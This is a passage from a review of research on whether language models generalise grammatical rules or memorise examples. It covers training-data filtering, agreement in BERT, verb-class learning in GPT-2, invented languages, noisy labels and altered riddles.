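| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Three of the four fell to about chance or below, which seems to clearly contradict the earlier studies. More training text usually raised accuracy on the full corpus, and it also increased the drop in accuracy from filtering.

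The choice of grammar probably explains much of the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately picked points of grammar that depend on a few particular words or on rare types of sentence. A model trained without any examples of "anymore" with a negative is unlikely to learn that the word needs one, however well it handles negation in general. With constructions like "a beautiful five days", the training text still contains the words and lacks only the combination.

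The size of the effect also depends on how the sentences are scored. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the total probabilities of the two sentences, which puts the longer one at a disadvantage, and adding "not" makes the correct sentence longer. For a model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, removing the examples with negatives lowered accuracy from 73% to 46%. When they divided by length, which favours the longer sentence in these pairs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 87%. The result for reflexive pronouns depended much less on the scoring method. They trained only one model for each condition. They suspect that the small loss for "there" is due to examples their filter missed.

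Even 5.6 billion tokens is a small fraction of the trillions used to train current models. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which training text affected small and large models in similar ways, and another in which the most influential sentences for larger models shared fewer words with the test. The second study suggests that large models may make more use of distantly related text, but nobody has tested this by retraining a current model without a construction.

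### Subject-verb agreement and word frequency

Researchers can also change how often a word occurs without removing it. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) did this to test whether BERT follows the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. Part of BERT's original training text is not public, so they trained their own versions on about 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how often each word occurred.

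In each test sentence they hid the verb and compared the model's scores for its two forms, such as "add" and "adds". Some sentences came from Wikipedia. Others were grammatical but meaningless, built from a set of 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". The table gives the share of errors for subjects and verbs that had occurred in the same training sentence and for those that never had.

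| Method | Natural, pair seen | Natural, pair unseen | Meaningless, pair seen | Meaningless, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Choose the form seen more often with the subject | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

BERT did nearly as well on unseen pairs as on seen ones, which a lookup table of word pairs could not do. But as with the unseen adjective pairs, the individual words had appeared in the training text and only their combination was new.

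Frequency still had a strong effect. In the meaningless sentences, BERT made errors in 2.2% of cases when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, but in 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for example, is 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. A model that always chose the more common form would have got every case in the second group wrong, so BERT was still using the subject to some extent in those cases.

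To confirm that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing any of 60 verbs from BERT's training text and put back a chosen number. In one series, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times. BERT made fewer errors as the number of examples increased. In another series, they kept one form at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other. BERT made more errors on the fixed form as the other became more common.

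The two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained one classifier to predict from BERT's internal representations whether a verb form was singular or plural, and another to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb. For rare verbs, the first classifier often failed, and the two classifiers' combined errors roughly matched BERT's own. The results suggest that BERT had learned the agreement rule but not which forms of rare verbs were singular and which were plural. It needed 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn this, although one clear example could in principle be enough.

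When one form was much more common than the other, the classifiers did no worse, so the information was still there, but BERT chose the common form anyway. Wei and colleagues describe BERT as struggling to overcome strong expectations from training. Suppose the subject makes the correct form 20 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model multiplies these odds by the relative frequency of the two forms. If the forms are equally common, the odds in favour of the correct one are 20 to 1. If the wrong form is 10 times as common, the odds fall to 2 to 1. If it is 100 times as common, they fall to 1 to 5, and the model chooses the wrong form.

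Such a model has a rule, though frequency sometimes outweighs it. But Wei and colleagues accept that BERT may have no rule at all for these verbs. The classifiers show that the network contains the information, which doesn't prove that BERT uses it to choose the verb.

### Agreement with another noun in between

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested the ordinary version of BERT on nine types of sentence separately, using 10,000 meaningless examples of each. In simple sentences such as "The window fails", BERT chose the right verb form nearly as reliably as in meaningful ones. But when a phrase containing another noun separated the subject from the verb, as in "The gift in the origins reflects", its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. The intervening noun always differed from the subject in number, so an average over mixed sentences, like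 the one in Wei and colleagues' study, can hide this failure.

BERT did much better at agreement in meaningful sentences than in meaningless ones with the same structure, and often better still in sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text. Lasri and colleagues also changed one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences. Changing the verb or the words just before it usually hurt performance most, even when those preceding words belonged to a separate clause that has no bearing on agreement. They conclude that part of BERT's ability is tied to particular words and may be memorised.

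Both studies are evidence against the models having learned a rule that applies equally to all words. Errors were linked to the verb's frequency in Wei and colleagues' experiments, and to unfamiliar words around the verb in Lasri and colleagues'. Lasri and colleagues suspect that unrelated words near the verb can mislead people too, but they did not test people on their meaningless sentences, so it is unclear how much better a person would do on "The gift in the origins reflects".

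## Whether general knowledge comes before word-by-word knowledge in training

Most of the experiments so far tested models at the end of training. By then, a model that learned general patterns first and how individual words are used later may behave exactly like one that learned in the opposite order. If a model treated verbs as a class before it could tell them apart, that would seem to count against exemplar-based generalisation, in which general patterns come from stored examples.

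Researchers who study how children learn language disagree about the same question. Some think children form general categories early and use them to learn new words. Young children can understand sentences with unfamiliar verbs from the sentence structure alone, and they say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard from an adult. Others think children first store what they hear and generalise slowly. Their evidence is that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard it with.

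### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested the two accounts on the smallest GPT-2. They studied four classes of verbs, using 450 checkpoints from the model's 400,000 training steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters).

| Class | Examples | Number of verbs | Preposition | Usual noun after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | give, sell | 35 | to | A recipient |
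| Motion | go, walk | 36 | to | A place |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet | 16 | with | A partner |
| Spray-load | spray, load | 16 | with | A substance |

They compared only classes that share a preposition, so that any difference in the model's predictions had to come from the verb. They cut off about 4,650 natural sentences just before the noun, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the", and recorded the probability the model gave to every possible next word. For each verb, they averaged these probabilities over all its sentences.

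To measure how different two verbs' predictions P and Q are, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

H is the entropy that Romain and colleagues used for articles, but with natural logarithms. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 0.693 when they have no words in common.

Suppose that "family" and "airport" are the only possible next words. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after "give", 0.7 and 0.3 after "sell", and 0.1 and 0.9 after "go". The average of "give" and "go" is 0.5 for each word, so

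$$D(\text{give}, \text{go}) = 0.693 - \frac{0.325 + 0.325}{2} = 0.368$$

$$D(\text{give}, \text{sell}) = 0.500 - \frac{0.325 + 0.611}{2} = 0.032$$

The item-level measure is the average divergence between a verb and the other verbs in its class. Once it rises above zero, the model has begun to distinguish verbs in the same class, such as "give" and "sell". The class-level measure is the share of verbs that are significantly further from the other class than from their own. Jian and Manning determined significance with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the divergences.

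The class distinction appeared about 50 steps before verbs of the same class began to differ for dative and motion verbs, but at the same time for reciprocal and spray-load verbs. The difference between classes peaked by step 3,000 at the latest, while verbs within a class kept moving apart until the end of training. Three training runs with different random starting points gave the same pattern. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 has a bias towards forming abstractions. But the 50-step lead comes from only one of the two comparisons, and it is a tiny part of the 400,000 training steps.

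Jian and Manning found a similar pattern in whether a verb takes an object ("astounded" does and "fallen" doesn't) and whether a relative clause leaves a gap after the preposition, as in "the person that Optimus spoke with". In both, class distinctions appeared as soon as individual examples began to differ. GPT-2 learned about objects before step 100, verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after about step 1,000, although they accept that this order may reflect how common each construction is. The model also learned relative clauses at about step 950 with reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 with datives, so it did not start by applying one rule for relative clauses to every verb.

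The order could still come from the training text, in which case a learner that only stored examples would show it too. To check, Jian and Manning counted the words that occurred with each verb in GPT-2's training corpus, adding 0.5 to every count so that no word had a probability of zero. As they counted more text, the dative verbs first moved apart and then came back together before the two classes separated. This is the reverse of GPT-2's order, and they took this to confirm that GPT-2 does not learn by storing examples.

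### Simulated learners with no classes

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied in August 2026 with two simulated learners that have no knowledge of classes but can still show the same order as GPT-2. Each learner estimates a verb's next words only from observations of that verb, so it can't generalise from one verb to another, for example from "give" to "sell".

The simulations had two classes, of 35 and 36 verbs, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words. Some of these were shared across both classes, some were shared within the verb's class, and the rest were mostly specific to that verb. Houghton and Kapatsinski tried 108 combinations of overlap and strength of preference, with 50 random versions of each.

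One learner has no noise. It starts by giving every word the same probability and moves smoothly towards the verb's true distribution:

$$\text{estimate} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{uniform} + \alpha \times \text{true distribution}$$

The value of α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. This learner seemed to learn the classes first in 85% of the 5,400 runs and the item differences first in 12%. Neither appeared in the remaining 3%. The exceptions were mostly runs in which verbs of the same class shared few words specific to that class and individual verbs had strongly uneven preferences.

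The two measures explain this result. Houghton and Kapatsinski dated class knowledge to when at least 10% of the verbs passed the rank test, and item knowledge to when the average divergence within a class stayed above 0.01. The rank test is relative, so it can detect very small but consistent differences, while the item measure requires the divergence to stay above a fixed threshold.

In the two-word example, when α is 0.1, the learner's probability for "family" is 0.54 after "give", 0.52 after "sell" and 0.46 after "go". The divergence is about 0.0002 between "give" and "sell" and 0.0032 between "give" and "go". With enough verbs, a rank test would already separate the classes, since "go" is 16 times as far from "give" as "sell" is. But the divergence between "give" and "sell" doesn't reach 0.01 until α is about 0.65. Both differences existed from the start of learning, but the item measure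 took longer to detect the one between "give" and "sell".

The other learner sees one word at a time, so chance affects its estimates. After n observations of a verb, its probability for a word is

$$P(\text{word}) = \frac{\text{count} + k}{n + kV}$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary and k is the smoothing parameter, the amount added to every count. With k at 0.001, the first word seen after a verb jumps from a probability of 0.001 to about 0.5. Two verbs of the same class then look very different as soon as they happen to occur with different words, and item differences come first. With k at 1, the same observation raises the probability only to about 0.002. The chance differences stay small, and the classes usually separate first.

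| k | Classes first | Items first | Same time | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

The same learner can therefore show either order, depending on how strongly it reacts to single observations. Jian and Manning's baseline, which learned items first, also used a k of 0.5. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulation, that value gives either order about equally often. When they made some verbs much more common than others, as in real text, the k at which the order switches rose to about 3 to 5. A learner with a k of 0.5 would then learn items first, as the baseline did. The comparison is loose because the real vocabulary is also far larger, which makes the same k smooth more.

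Jian and Manning judged the onsets from graphs, so Houghton and Kapatsinski set exact thresholds of their own. Varying these thresholds made no difference in the two cases they checked. They say they could not test the thresholds on GPT-2 itself because its checkpoints aren't public. However, Jian and Manning list the checkpoints as free to download, so this test should be possible.

### What the order leaves open

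The simulations show that the order of the two onsets is poor evidence for abstraction. They don't show that GPT-2 learns each verb separately, which is very unlikely because it uses the same parameters for all verbs. Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that transformers may still learn abstractions first.

Tests on unseen items avoid the problem. Early in training, Pythia correctly ordered about 85% of the adjective pairs it had not yet seen. A learner that stored each pair separately would have to guess. A comparable test for verbs would remove sentences that use "sell" with "to" from the training text and check whether the model still predicted a recipient after "sell".

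Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that class knowledge and item knowledge can be separated in a network. This goes further than their criticism of the measures, because if the two can't be separated, neither can come first. They cite work by Kapatsinski in which transformers combine observations of a word with the average for similar words, relying more on the average when the word is rare. A transformer would then behave like a learner with a high k, since single observations would have little effect.

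They argue that such averaging is not in itself evidence of abstraction, because it can result from the way a network represents similar words. That is reasonable if abstraction means keeping a separate record of the class. But a model that uses other verbs to predict what follows a rare one is generalising in a way that neither simulated learner can. It could be doing so by analogy, so the averaging doesn't show that the model has learned a rule.

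### An artificial language with known probabilities

Nobody knows how well a model could predict a sentence of natural English from general knowledge alone. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, solved this problem by inventing a language with 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence has one word from each category, in the order ABCDE, with the U word either first or last.

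Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE strings. They combined each of these strings with every U word in both positions, which made a million sentences. They kept another 5,000 strings for testing.

They measured knowledge in bits, as Morris and colleagues did. A model that knows nothing about the language gives each of the 60 words the same probability in all six positions, so a sentence takes

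$$6 \log_2 60 = 35.44 \text{ bits}$$

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, gives the same probability to all 2 × 10⁶ grammatical sentences:

$$\log_2 (2 \times 10^6) = 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

The difference, 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51 bits, is the most compression a model can achieve by knowing the grammar. If a model compresses its training sentences further than this on average, the extra compression must come from memory of those sentences.

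A model that had memorised the million training sentences and gave no probability to any others would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence. This is only one bit less than a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar would need, because the training data contains half of all possible sentences. Much of the evidence for memorisation therefore comes from held-out sentences, since a memorising model should come to give them low probability.

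In all three models that Wang and colleagues trained, scores for training and held-out sentences at first improved together, towards −14.51 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed close to that value. In the two larger models, scores for training sentences later fell below it while those for held-out sentences got worse, most of all in the largest model. At step 5,000, a held-out sentence ranked about the same as a typical training sentence. By the end, the middle model gave a higher probability to about 88% of training sentences than to a typical held-out one, and the largest did so for close to 100%. The pattern was the same in all three random versions of the experiment.

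A rough calculation suggests that size mattered because it limited how much each model could memorise. Memorising which half of the 100,000 strings was in the training data takes about 100,000 bits. Their published dimensions imply that the three models have roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 200,000 parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, they could store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The smallest model therefore had far too little capacity, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty.

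Even the largest model learned the grammar first, although it could have memorised everything. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Morris and colleagues' finding that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then generalise. The two results needn't conflict, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of text, while Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. The late memorisation also took a lot of repetition. A million steps of 128 sentences each amount to 128 passes through the training data. Each ABCDE string occurs 20 times per pass, so it appeared about 2,560 times in total.

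Comparing the model with the baseline can show whether it has memorised whole sentences, but not whether it has learned a grammar or only a table of word pairs. Every B word follows every A word in hundreds of the training strings, so a model that only counted bigrams would learn to give each possible next word a probability of about one in ten. It would reach almost exactly 20.93 bits on both familiar and held-out sentences. Frequency matching could therefore explain the early phase, but verbatim memorisation could not.

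Another experiment by Wang and colleagues does more to address frequency matching. In a different invented language, M words always come before N words, and P words before Q words. They averaged the lists of numbers that represent the M words, did the same for the P words, and blended the two averages in different proportions to make artificial words. Early in training, the model predicted an N word after a blend closer to M, and its predictions shifted smoothly towards Q words as the blend moved towards P. A table of bigram frequencies could not produce this pattern, because it has no entries for the artificial words. In the largest model, the pattern was in place by step 300 but later broke down. Eventually the model no longer predicted an N word even after the exact average of the M words, though it mostly still did after real M words. This looks like a change from knowledge of a category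 to knowledge of its members, although the early behaviour would also fit analogy with the nearest words.

### Memorising wrong labels

Researchers can also test when a model memorises by randomly changing some of the answers in its fine-tuning data. No general pattern predicts the wrong answers, so the model can reproduce them only by memorising them.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and other things in text, after changing up to half of the labels. At first, BERT's performance rose quickly on both the training data and new text. It then levelled off for several passes through the data, during which BERT mostly gave the mislabelled words their true labels. BERT memorised the wrong labels only after this plateau, and its performance on new text then fell. If training stopped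 during the plateau, having 30% of the labels wrong lowered BERT's performance on new text by only 0.9%.

During fine-tuning, BERT gave the wrong labels such low probabilities compared with the right ones that Tänzer and colleagues could pick out the wrong labels automatically, with an F1 score above 0.9. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other BERT-type models, went through the same three phases. A network with BERT's design but no pre-training performed worse and had no plateau. The order therefore seems to depend on general knowledge that BERT already had, and the experiment can't show how BERT acquired it during pre-training.

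The plateau is relevant to the article study because an unusual article in the British National Corpus is a little like a wrong label, in that it differs from what most speakers would choose. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for only one pass. At that stage in Tänzer and colleagues' experiment, BERT was still learning general patterns, which makes it even less likely that it had memorised individual articles in the article study. The result also supports the objection that a model trained on inconsistent choices will give the usual one, whether or not it has a rule.

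BERT resisted wrong labels, but it also ignored correct labels that were rare. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the examples of one type of name, BERT needed about 25 examples before it used the label at all and about 100 to use it well. In a set of biomedical texts, it needed almost 50 before it started using the label. A learner that stored each case and copied the label of the most similar one could use a label after a single example.

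General patterns don't always come first. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that small two-layer networks memorised wrong answers faster than they learned the correct ones when trained on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, as on a clock. The networks also formed a general solution internally, but fitting the wrong answers kept it from showing in their output. A test of output alone could therefore miss general knowledge that a network already has. These networks had no pre-training and did a very different task, so the result doesn't contradict the one for BERT.

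### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

English requires both general and word-by-word knowledge, since a speaker needs a way to form "walked" and also has to remember "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a simple network can learn both.

In Farné and colleagues' model, each example is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden rule multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, and the sign of the total gives the label. For a fraction ε of the training examples, a coin toss decides the label instead. These are the "facts", which the learner can only memorise. They measured how often the learner mislabelled new examples of the rule and, separately, how often it mislabelled the facts.

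A learner that can only use a weighted sum must trade off learning the hidden rule against fitting the facts. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because the coin tosses have nothing to do with the rule. To fit the facts, it has to distort its weights, which makes its predictions for new examples worse.

A learner with spare capacity can escape this. Farné and colleagues studied kernel regression, which behaves like a very wide network with only its last layer trained. It predicts a label from the new example's similarity to all the training examples. In a simple version, the similarity of two examples is

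$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\, \rho + \mu_\star^2\, \rho^2$$

Here ρ is the overlap between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 for an example compared with itself. For two different lists of 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically about ±0.01, and its square is 0.0001. The ρ² part is therefore almost zero unless the same example appears again. This lets the ρ² part store the label of one example with hardly any effect on the others, while the ρ part learns the rule.

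The balance between the two parts decides the outcome. For one standard way of measuring error during training (squared error), the learner memorises every fact and also learns the rule as well as this method ever can when

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1 - \varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

The ratio is 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.28 when half of them are, so more facts require more memory capacity. If the ratio is lower, the learner has to give up some facts to learn the rule as well as possible, while at a higher ratio it keeps the facts but learns the rule less well. In one example with a tenth of the labels random, this method's lowest achievable error on new cases was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

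In the long run, with 100 times as much data, kernel regression's error on new cases falls to about a tenth, whereas the best possible method's falls to about a hundredth. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn at the faster rate and still remember the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* takes up a version of this question for simplified transformers. One of its constructions keeps the rule and the remaining details of each example in separate parts of the network's representation. So the two kinds of knowledge can be separate in a transformer, although this doesn't show that training on English separates them.

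The mathematics also makes the distinction between rules and exemplars less sharp. Kernel regression compares new cases with stored ones, much like the exemplar model that Hofmann and colleagues fitted to GPT-J's choices. But with enough data, it learns the hidden rule to any desired accuracy.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own representations, using 6,144 photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels given to 1,228 cars. They trained a two-layer and a four-layer network, then refitted only the final step of each with different penalties against fitting individual cases. The four-layer version that was best at telling cats from dogs still remembered every car's label, while the best two-layer version did not remember all of them.

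A network can easily distinguish these cars from cats and dogs, but exceptions in English are harder to distinguish from regular words, since nothing in the form of "go" marks it as irregular. Unlike the labels of the cars, many English exceptions also share a pattern, as "sang" and "rang" do, and a learner can extend it to new words. Some adults did this when they gave "glang" as the past tense of "gling".

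## Rules made up for the test and results found in no corpus

Counting phrases, retraining a model without a construction and following a model through training all require information about the training text. Most developers of large recent models keep that text secret. Researchers can test a model without this information by making up a rule that its training text is unlikely to contain, stating the rule in the prompt and checking whether the model follows it.

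In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to test the "stochastic parrot" claim. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, and people often use it to mean that language models only recombine patterns from their training text. The 2026 paper tested a strong version of this claim, that a model's output depends only on superficial patterns such as which words tend to occur together, which is close to frequency matching.

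### The invented languages

In the hardest task, models had to translate two sentences into a code of digits and punctuation marks. The prompt described the code but gave no sample translation. It spelled out the numbers ("three", "five") so that a model could not copy the digits. The table shows the code for "Her mother's cat was happy".

| English | Code | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 354 | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive (4) |
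| mother's | 756 | male parent (7), female (5), possessive for other words (6) |
| cat | 8 | cat (8) |
| was happy | 95! | to be (9), past (5), positive emotion (!) |

Each space becomes 0 and a dash ends the sentence, which gives 354075608095!-. The digit 5 means "female" in the first two words and "past" in the verb. The other sentence, "His cat's father was sad", becomes 3408607095#-.

Another task was to translate from one invented language into another. The ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, where -jx marks the past. A model that copied the verb endings would therefore change the tense.

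In the double-verb task, the models wrote a story in a version of English where every clause has an extra, irrelevant verb marked with -qw. One version of the prompt added that the extra verb should feel random and be unrelated to the real one. This goes against ordinary English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related in meaning.

The simplest task was to write a story in a language whose words consist of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "qj", with optional vowels. A control prompt listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. If models were only copying unusual letters from the prompt, the two prompts should have similar effects.

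Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 answers per task from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Llama 3 was the only model that had not been further trained to follow instructions.

### Scores and typical errors

For the digit code, Zimmerman and colleagues measured how many short character sequences an answer shared with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Some answers were exactly right, which is stronger evidence than any similarity score. Choosing all 26 characters at random from the ten digits and three punctuation marks would give the correct answer about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

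In the other translation task, the output of all five set-ups was closer to the correct answer than random strings were, but random strings are easy to beat. A model that just copied the source sentences would write "Mary" three times and both verb roots, all of which belong in the correct answer. Comparing the output with copied sentences would have been more informative.

The table shows the median share of rare letter pairs in the stories. For the first three rows, the researchers removed any text around the story, such as Qwen3's intermediate steps.

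| Model | English story | English story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 without thinking (full output) | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 (full output) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Except in Llama 3, the instruction to use the letter pairs had far more effect than seeing them, so the models weren't simply echoing the prompt. But the control prompt ends by asking for a story in English, and English stories usually follow such requests in any training text. The score also counts only letter pairs, so a model could score well by stringing them together without telling a story.

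The double-verb task depends more on meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each marked verb was to the nearest other verb, where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean unrelated. Their published scores imply a median of about 0.9 with the basic prompt, so the models mostly added a verb close in meaning to the real one. When the prompt asked for unrelated verbs, the median fell to between 0.17 and 0.34. Even Llama 3 shifted towards less similar verbs.

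Many errors were systematic. In one story, GPT-4o added an unrelated verb but put the ending on the original verb, as in "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly". Llama 3 and Qwen3 without thinking both produced "togetherqw", although "together" isn't a verb. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes wrote "sqw" instead of "qw", perhaps because English verbs often end in "s". It also sometimes spent its whole word limit on intermediate steps and never answered. Llama 3 often repeated the instructions or began writing something like a homework sheet.

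### Searches in public corpora

To check whether the models could have memorised the tasks, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight public corpora for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, using Infini-gram, the search tool from the adjective study. The largest corpora had 4.6 trillion tokens. Neither the translation answers nor the distinctive phrases from the prompts occurred in any of the eight corpora.

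The only partial match was a paraphrase of one of the digit code's roughly 17 instructions, that 0 is the space symbol. This paraphrase occurred one to four times in six of the corpora. The examples inspected came from a manual for embroidery software and a forum question about email links, where "%20" stands for a space.

They also used Infini-gram as an n-gram model. It finds the longest stretch at the end of a text that also occurs in the corpus, and predicts whatever most often follows that stretch. They tried 12 starting texts, some with part of the answer already filled in. For one shortened version of the digit-code prompt, the most likely next token in at least one corpus was part of the correct answer, but in the wrong place. For the other 11, the model predicted no part of the answer from any of the corpora.

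These checks make verbatim memorisation very unlikely and show that local word counts can't produce the answers. However, the training texts of GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 3 aren't public, so the eight corpora are only proxies for them. The check is most direct for OLMo 2, whose training text is public, but OLMo 2 showed no sign of following the digit code. The best translations came from Qwen3, for which the check is weaker. OLMo 2's results on the story and double-verb tasks are useful because they don't depend on a proxy.

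The rules may also have leaked to the models during the project. Zimmerman and colleagues developed the rules by trying them out on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and ChatGPT seemed to remember fragments of one rule weeks later. They think it very unlikely that this affected the results but can't exclude it.

A search for exact phrases also can't show that the type of task is new. "Conlang" and "constructed language" occur about 421,000 times in OLMo 2's training text. Models have probably seen many invented languages, secret codes and translation puzzles, and may have learned a general procedure from them, such as replacing each word according to a key. Qwen3's thinking mode would make such a procedure easier to follow, because the model can work out "354" before moving on to "756". Applying a familiar procedure to new symbols is still generalisation, but it could come from analogy with earlier puzzles.

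### Following a stated rule

A language model isn't told when to use "the", so if it has a rule for articles, it must have learned it from its training text. But the invented-language prompts state the rule, so following it shows only that the model can apply a rule it has been given. A person can likewise follow a printed rule of German grammar without having learned any German by ear.

The tasks require some knowledge from training. To add a second verb to every clause, a model must recognise verbs, and to make the second verb irrelevant, it must distinguish related verbs from unrelated ones. Researchers could test the use of articles similarly by asking a model to put an invented ending on every noun whose referent the reader can already identify. They could compare its answers with the 2,200 passages that Divjak and colleagues marked by hand.

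Even a perfect score would not show that the model uses this distinction when choosing between "a" and "the". In Bonial and colleagues' study, models could pick out invented adjectives like "asneld" when asked, but did not apply the restriction on such adjectives when choosing a word order.

Some tests give the model examples instead of a rule, which is closer to learning from text. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses puzzles from linguistics competitions, where the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers delete some of the sentences and record which questions depend on them. If a model still answers correctly after the only evidence for a rule is deleted, it probably got the answer from somewhere other than the puzzle.

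*MatheMagic* (2025) gave models examples of arithmetic with altered rules. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted as the number of examples grew, but they still gave the ordinary arithmetic answer more often than chance. Smaller models did so even more often. The models had to overcome a familiar pattern, as BERT had to when the correct form of a verb was far rarer than the wrong one.

Learning from examples in a prompt differs from learning in training because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that models can form abstractions that go beyond superficial patterns, and that models may learn these abstractions from statistics. They don't claim to show human-like understanding or reasoning. They also didn't give the tasks to people, so Qwen3's scores can't be compared with human scores.

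### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Researchers can also take a task that a model has almost certainly seen and change it slightly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) predicts that if an edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that recalls the answer will tend to give the old one, while a model that works it out will give a new one. It also predicts that if an edit changes only the wording, a model that works out the answer should be unaffected, while one that relies on recall may fail.

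*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early example cited by Zimmerman and colleagues, showed that models' scores on school mathematics problems can fall when researchers modify the problems in controlled ways. Tests from 2025 found larger effects. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), models' scores often fell by more than 50% on 158 subtly changed text problems. Models that reasoned at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, did no better on the changed problems than other models.

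In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models solved 25 well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse than people on 149 altered versions, often giving the solution to the original puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports similar failures on versions made trivially easy. The same models could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle seems to have caused the failures.

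*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with people. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 30 riddles and their altered versions ten times each, and each of 100 people answered six of the 60 questions.

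| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The models and the people had almost the same overall scores but did poorly on different questions. Comparing only the overall scores would have made the models look very human-like.

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This links the errors to memorisation of particular riddles more directly than a fall in the average score does.

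But memory of particular riddles may not explain all of the errors. In about 91% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models treated the question as needing a trick when it did not. They may have learned that such questions usually have trick answers and applied this generalisation too widely. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be a reasonable inference from the training text, but argue that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick.

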